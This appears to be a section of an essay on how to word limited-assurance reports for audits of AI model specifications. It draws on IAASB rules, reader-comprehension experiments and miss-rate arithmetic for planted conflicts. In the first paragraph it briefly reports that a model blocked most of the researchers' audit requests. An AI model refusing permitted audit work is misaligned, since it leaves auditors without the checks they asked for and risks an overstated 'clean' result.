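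The search must be careful however cautiously the conclusion is worded. The IAASB requires even limited assurance to be "meaningful", so that it raises readers' confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount. The report must summarise the work and state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than in a reasonable-assurance engagement. Accountants who cannot obtain enough evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. That rule would matter for audits by language models. When Xie and colleagues tried Claude Fable 5.1, it blocked most of their requests. An auditor who counted blocked requests as checks that found no conflict could call a specification clean when the model had examined very little of it.

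Readers do not fully understand the difference between the two kinds of assurance. In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) showed the same company disclosure about water management to experienced auditors and to MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors. The students trusted the disclosure less with limited assurance than with reasonable assurance. They still trusted it more than the auditors did when assurance was limited, but there was no such gap when it was reasonable. The auditors' confidence is a sensible benchmark because they know how much work each kind of assurance involves, although the experiment did not test whether their confidence matched how often such disclosures are wrong.

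Explicitly comparing limited and reasonable assurance seems to help readers tell them apart. Low and Boo (2012), in *Do contrasting statements improve users’ understanding of different assurance levels*, tested assurance reports with and without a statement comparing their amount of evidence and level of assurance with those of the other kind. Without the statement, readers could not tell the two kinds apart. Better-informed readers could when only the limited reports included it, as the rules then required, but less informed readers needed it in both kinds of report.

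Describing the work may help less. In the experiment reported in *Communicating Assurance Using Practitioner-Customized Procedures*, readers saw an assurance report on greenhouse gas emissions. Some versions included a procedure essential for reasonable assurance, and others explicitly stated that the accountants had not carried it out. Readers' confidence did not differ significantly between the two. Someone who does not know what a procedure achieves probably cannot judge what its absence means. A reader who learns that a model checked 32 units of rules five times may also be unable to judge what that means.

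### Wording a clean report

Suppose auditors search an invented specification, find no conflicts and test the procedure on 60 planted ones. They could justifiably write:

> We searched version 4 of the specification for pairs of rules at the same authority level that cannot both be followed, using five runs of one language model and two human reviewers, and found none. The same procedure found 57 of 60 conflicts we had planted in copies of the document.

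"57 of 60" is more informative than "95% recall" because a reader can work out from it that the miss rate could be as high as 12%. A test that found 19 of 20 would also have 95% recall, but its miss rate could be as high as 22%.

The sentence gives no probability that the specification is free of conflicts, because that probability also depends on $m$, which readers can estimate themselves. If similar specifications contain five conflicts on average, the chance that none remain is 78% at a miss rate of 5% and 54% at 12%. If natural conflicts are harder to find than the planted ones and the search catches only 60% of them, the chance is 13.5%.

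Since describing a procedure may not be enough for readers to judge it, the report should go on to state the limits directly:

> The procedure may miss a larger share of natural conflicts than of planted ones. We did not search for conflicts between authority levels or among three or more rules, and we did not test whether any model follows the specification. This search gives substantially less assurance than several independent searches by different models and people would give.

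The last sentence makes the kind of comparison that helped readers in Low and Boo's experiment. It does not present a full human review as the higher standard, because human reviewers in He and colleagues' test found only 44% of the errors in the category that includes contradictory clauses. Readers' response to the count of planted conflicts is harder to predict, since the experiments on assurance reports did not test such a figure. Some readers may misread 57 out of 60 as a 95% chance that the specification is consistent.
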